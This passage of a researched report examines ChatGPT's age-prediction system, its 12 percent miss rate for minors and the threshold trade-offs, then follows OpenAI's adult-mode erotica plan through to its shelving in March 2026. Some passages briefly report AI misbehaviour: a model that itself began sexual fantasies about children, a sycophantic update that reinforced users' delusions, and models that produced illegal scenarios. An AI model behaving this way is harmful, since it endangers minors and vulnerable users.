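In January OpenAI said age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks", later than elsewhere, to account for regional requirements. Four months later, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still said it would come soon. By November the help page said that users in Italy who verified their age would be exempt from age prediction, which implies that the system was already running there. Italy is also the only country the page names where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document.

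### The 12 percent figure

OpenAI's January announcement included no accuracy figures. In August, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the company had still not published its rates of false positives (adults flagged as minors) and false negatives (minors the system misses), according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point been treating about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Journal put the number of users under 18 at about 100 million a week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the same numbers, but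 neither article gives the date or method of OpenAI's measurement, so the rate may have changed since.

If the software misses 12 percent of 100 million minors, it fails to identify 12 million. The real number could be lower, because the software only needs to find teenagers who claim to be adults. If half of the minors gave their true age and the software missed 12 percent of the rest, it would miss 6 million. But if OpenAI measured the rate across all minors, including those who gave their true age, the total would still be 12 million, or 24 percent of the 50 million who claimed to be adults.

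### Why fewer missed minors means more misflagged adults

No comparable figure is available for misflagged adults, so the effect on them can only be illustrated with an assumed rate. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Subtracting the 100 million minors leaves roughly 900 million adults, or nine for every minor, so even a small error rate among adults has a large effect. If age prediction misflagged 5 percent of them, 45 million adults would be placed in teen accounts. With 88 million teenagers placed correctly, adults would hold about a third of all teen accounts.

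Age-prediction software usually scores each account on how likely its user is to be under 18. The company then picks a threshold, and every account that scores above it becomes a teen account. Lowering the threshold identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults. The table shows how this might work for 100 million minors and 900 million adults. All the rates except the 12 percent are invented.

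| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults misflagged | Adults' share of teen accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% (5 million) | 12% (108 million) | 53% |
| Middle | 12% (12 million) | 5% (45 million) | 34% |
| High | 25% (25 million) | 1% (9 million) | 11% |

By itself, the 12 percent figure is a poor measure of how good the software is, because OpenAI could bring it down to zero by treating every user as a teenager. Outsiders would need both error rates, measured at the same threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better model or more information about users.

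OpenAI's stated policy of caution implies a low threshold for treating a user as a teenager, but the company also has commercial reasons to keep the threshold high. It shows no advertising in teen accounts, and TechRadar found angry adults threatening to cancel their subscriptions over the prospect of an age check.

### A week of posing as teenagers

Separately from its before-and-after test of teen accounts, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether age prediction would detect apparent minors using accounts registered to adults. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Fowler reports that none of the accounts became a teen account.

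The testers then repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT took this into account in its replies, one of which described how much people's development can differ "at 13". OpenAI's system still classified the accounts as adult.

OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting whatever age a user states. This makes some sense, because an adult may write as a 13-year-old in a story or paste in a child's question. The testers also stopped after a week, but OpenAI says a prediction can take two weeks, so the system might have moved the accounts later. The Institute's summary does not include the number of accounts, so readers cannot calculate an error rate to compare with the 12 percent.

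The test is better evidence of delay. Fowler considers seven days a long time for a child to go without the protections, and two weeks would be worse. OpenAI's answer also doesn't explain why repeated statements of age, on top of a week of childish topics, did not count as several signals. The company could respond to such statements by applying full teenage protections while it finishes its assessment, which is close to what it promised in September 2025. An adult who was joking would then have to verify their age or wait for a new prediction.

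### Privacy and the demand for stricter proof

Privacy advocates and many adult users think OpenAI already learns too much about people in order to guess their age, while child-safety groups think its guesses are too unreliable.

Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* groups the system with the software YouTube uses to infer age from behaviour. It objects on privacy grounds that such a system gathers ever more data, which is also useful for improving the model. The analyst Carmi Levy made a similar point about constant data collection in a CTV News report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*.

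OpenAI argues that estimating age is less intrusive than demanding proof of it. In its European blueprint, it says that prediction tools should collect as little sensitive personal data as possible and that users should be able to appeal. An online service would hold most of the signals OpenAI lists anyway. But using the topics of people's conversations to classify them is a further use of that material, and it fits poorly with Altman's comparison of these conversations to talking with a doctor. To stop the predictions, users can email OpenAI to object or, if their account is eligible, verify their age with Persona. A person who dislikes behavioural profiling may therefore have to provide a selfie or an identity document to avoid it.

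The selfie check has also drawn complaints. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for calling Persona's check fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric. Some of the misflagged adults in TechRadar's report were paying subscribers. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and others feared that OpenAI was preparing to identify everyone or would train its models on the images. These posts show that misflagging happens, but not how often. OpenAI says that it never sees the images, that Persona deletes them, and that people whom age prediction places in a teen account don't have to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT. Adults who decline can indeed keep using it, but only with a teenager's restrictions.

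Child-safety groups focus on the minors the system misses. Fowler wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before giving anyone access. The GUARD Act's universal age checks would go further than either proposal. Torney told Engadget that the system detects nowhere near all the teenagers on ChatGPT and that some will try to get around it, for instance with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, objected that OpenAI's announcements included no way to hold the company accountable.

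OpenAI opposes universal age checks, arguing that rules should avoid "unnecessary barriers for all users" and that protective defaults can cover the doubtful cases. This argument has some force, because with 900 million adults and 12 million missed minors, about 75 adults would have to prove their age for every missed minor the checks caught. But it depends on strong defaults, and OpenAI says the ones that apply during an age assessment are weaker than those in a teen account.

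The European blueprint also suggests that operating systems or app stores could supply a user's age. People would then not need to prove their age to each chatbot company, but the companies that run those systems and stores would need a reliable way to establish it.

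## The promise of erotica for adults and its withdrawal

OpenAI wanted to know its users' ages partly so it could give adults more freedom. On 14 October 2025, the day after Newsom signed SB 243, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age. The planned setting became known as adult mode.

### Altman's announcement

Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Within weeks, users would be able to make ChatGPT respond in a very human-like way or act like a friend. Erotica for "verified adults" would follow in December, as OpenAI extended its age checks. Altman added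 in a separate post that users "won't get it unless you ask for it", according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025).

The next day Altman wrote that the post "blew up on the erotica point" more than he expected, and that erotica was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". He said OpenAI would still forbid uses that harm others, and would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently from other users. He did not explain how OpenAI would recognise such a crisis, as The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* pointed out.

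### OpenAI's earlier rules on sexual content

OpenAI's limits on erotica were much older than the recent restrictions, though Altman presented allowing it as part of loosening them. Steven Adler, who led product safety at the company in 2021, described the limits' origin in a New York Times op-ed reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. A customer was using OpenAI's models to run a text-based role-playing game, and the stories often turned into sexual fantasies, some about children or violent abductions. Sometimes the player started these and sometimes the model did. One analysis found lewd content in more than 30 percent of players' conversations. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says the main worry was users' intense attachment to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental-health problems.

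In its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI still told its models not to produce erotica, but said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". A spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". In a report on OpenAI, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American anti-pornography group, objected even to exploring the idea (NCOSE, 2024).

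The February 2025 revision went further, prohibiting outright only sexual content involving minors and letting models produce erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* quoted a passage in which OpenAI wrote that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode". Two months later, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT would write graphic erotica even on accounts registered to minors. OpenAI said it was rolling out a fix, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for verified adults, says OpenAI boss*.

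On a podcast in August 2025, Altman was asked for a decision that had put the world's interests ahead of OpenAI's growth, and he answered that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. He said he was proud of how rarely such temptations distracted it, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. His promise of erotica in October did not strictly contradict this answer, since written erotica is not an avatar, but only two months earlier he had used OpenAI's restraint about sexual products as evidence of its priorities.

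### The case for adult mode

Altman mainly argued that adults should decide for themselves. In his September essay, he wrote of extending freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". In October he compared erotica to R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". On this view, society can keep some material from children while allowing adults to see it, and an AI company has no special authority to be stricter.

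Supporters also cared about fiction. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) argued that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", but some users thought ChatGPT fell short of that. One thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, urged the company to stop "sterilizing art" and introduce an age-verified adult mode.

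Others wanted franker talk about sex. The forum post *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* argued that it made little sense for models to behave as if human sexuality went no further than basic sex education. It added that people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings. If so, an official setting with an age check might be safer than the existing workarounds.

The last argument concerned the burden that rules made for a few users place on most others. That burden is real but usually small for each person, such as a refused story or a stilted answer, while the harm to someone in crisis can be fatal. Altman's answer was to apply different rules to different people, which works only if OpenAI can tell them apart.

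### The commercial motive and rival chatbots

Many critics thought OpenAI promised erotica because it needed the money. It was losing more than it earned while investors valued it at $500 billion. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's China Policy Lab, who said that erotica would bring "quick money" because subscriptions were not earning much. Analysts at Deutsche Bank had found that spending on ChatGPT in Europe had stalled. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* made the same charge in its title.

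Altman had denied that ChatGPT was being made friendlier to increase use, saying it was "not because we are usage-maxxing". But he also suggested that erotic content would raise growth and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. A commercial motive is a reason to want more than the company's word that the product is safe, though it does not refute the argument for adults' freedom.

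Rivals had already shown there was demand. Elon Musk's xAI offered paying users of its chatbot Grok a flirtatious anime character called Ani, and Qian counted about 29 million active users of chatbots built for romantic or sexual bonding. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought OpenAI was trying to keep its existing users while winning others from specialised services such as Replika.

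The business also carried risks. Civitai, a site for AI-generated art, allowed sexual content from the start and became a hub for pornography, including fake images of celebrities. Under pressure from credit card processors and a new American law, it blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, and engagement fell.

### Access by minors

The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks and would move their children to other chatbots. He asked Altman, "Why take the risk?" (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). Jenny Kim, a lawyer involved in a suit against Meta over Instagram's effects on teenagers, asked how OpenAI would keep children out.

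OpenAI pointed Nolan to its promise to treat doubtful cases as under 18, and said adults could prove their age to unlock adult features. How well this answers Cuban and Kim depends on which check would have controlled access to adult mode. Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggests age verification with a selfie or identity document. With that check, a teenager might still use a parent's account, but errors in age prediction would matter much less. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI was relying on age prediction rather than firm identity checks. If so, minors whom the system mistook for adults, at one point 12 percent of all minors, could have turned on adult mode.

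Engadget estimated that such an error rate would have let millions of minors access erotic chats. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because adult mode was optional and not every minor the system missed would have asked for it. Even a small fraction of them would have been a large number of children.

Cuban's deeper worry was that children would become attached to a chatbot without their parents' knowledge. "This is not about porn," he wrote. OpenAI's ban on romantic roleplay with minors addresses this for users the company has identified as teenagers, but it would not have protected minors it had mistaken for adults and let into adult mode.

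### Emotional dependence among adults

Some critics were worried about adults, so better age checks would not have satisfied them. Haley McNamara, NCOSE's executive director, warned in a statement (NCOSE, 2025) that people who feel loved by software built to keep them engaged may become dependent on it. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, told Fox News (*Lawsuit claims OpenAI loosed rules on suicide talk before teen's death*) that Altman wanted to introduce erotica "so that you're even more dependent on it". Qian worried about how a sycophantic chatbot that offers explicit content around the clock would affect real-world relationships.

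The evidence for this worry was suggestive. McNamara cited research in which adults who used romantic or sexual AI, especially young men, reported more depression and lower life satisfaction. But depressed or lonely people may be more likely to seek out such tools. Nearly one in three of the 1,012 American adults surveyed by Vantage Point Counseling Services said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That would be more than 80 million people nationwide, far more than Qian's count of users on dedicated services. Either most of these relationships form on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, or the survey overstates how common they are.

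OpenAI's own users gave more direct evidence that adults were already forming strong attachments to ChatGPT without an adult mode. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users mourned lost friendships and romances, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to bring the old model back. It was unknown whether erotica would have deepened these attachments.

Altman replied that adult mode would be optional, that users in crisis would be treated differently, and that ChatGPT would try to help people achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". These assurances do not cover a user who grows dependent over months without ever appearing to be in crisis. People who put adults' freedom first may accept that risk, as societies do with alcohol and gambling. OpenAI's critics did not accept it, partly because the company designs the product and profits from its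 use.

### Whether OpenAI had solved the mental-health problems

Adler objected mainly to Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the mental-health risks. He thought Altman had offered little evidence and said the company should prove the claim. Later in October, OpenAI published figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. Adler called this a small step, because without earlier figures nobody could tell whether the situation had improved. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter.

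Adler's distrust had a precedent in the sycophantic update of spring 2025, which had reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* went beyond Adler's call for transparency, arguing that voluntary promises had failed and that the law needed to require safety.

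OpenAI's answer was weak. Altman referred to "new tools" without listing them. Parental controls had been available for only two weeks and did nothing for adults, and age prediction was not yet running. OpenAI told CNBC that it was making it easier for some users in crisis to reach emergency services, but did not report any results.

### The delays and the Expert Council

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside researchers in fields such as psychology and child development. OpenAI had introduced the council only hours before Altman's October post, which also surprised the company's staff.

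All eight members opposed the plan, according to the Wall Street Journal. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would inevitably gain access to it. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council could not stop the project, because OpenAI had said in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for its own decisions. It had already told the members that it intended to go ahead.

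Employees had raised similar concerns, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards ever more extreme content, and the displacement of real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy, also opposed adult mode and was later fired. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not because of her opposition.

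In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company was working on higher priorities, including ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," the spokesperson said, but getting it right would take more time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. The Decoder reported that the company also cited internal concerns and technical challenges.

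Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that adult mode would produce erotic text at launch, but no erotic images, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson described the content as smut rather than pornography. The text-only limit would also have made a launch in Britain easier, because the Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica.

Even in text, OpenAI was still struggling to allow erotica while blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material. Its models had learned to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it difficult to make them produce it reliably. When the engineers trained them on data that included sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, The Next Web reported. Street Grace's *ChatGPT to allow production of “erotica”* had warned in October that people would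 use the feature to create abuse material.

### The shelving in March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company confirmed the hold to the newspaper, according to Android Authority. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on how explicit chats and attachment to chatbots affect people before deciding whether to release the feature. It also said it was concentrating on its core products, the reason it had also given that week for closing Sora, its video generator.

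The newspaper's anonymous sources described a less voluntary withdrawal. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and some employees doubted that erotica served the company's mission. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes the investors' criticism and internal resistance as the decisive factors. Investors had a recent example of the danger in Grok, which some countries restricted because its users had flooded X with images that undressed real people, including minors. OpenAI had also just told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business.

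The two accounts are compatible. A company cutting back on minor projects would naturally start with one that its staff, advisers and investors disliked. OpenAI had mentioned internal concerns in early March, and when it later called for research, it conceded much of what the critics had argued about dependence. If OpenAI did not know in March 2026 how sexual chats affected people, it also did not know in October 2025, when Altman promised them for December.

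OpenAI had not revived the plan by early September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. The press had not reported a launch by the start of December.
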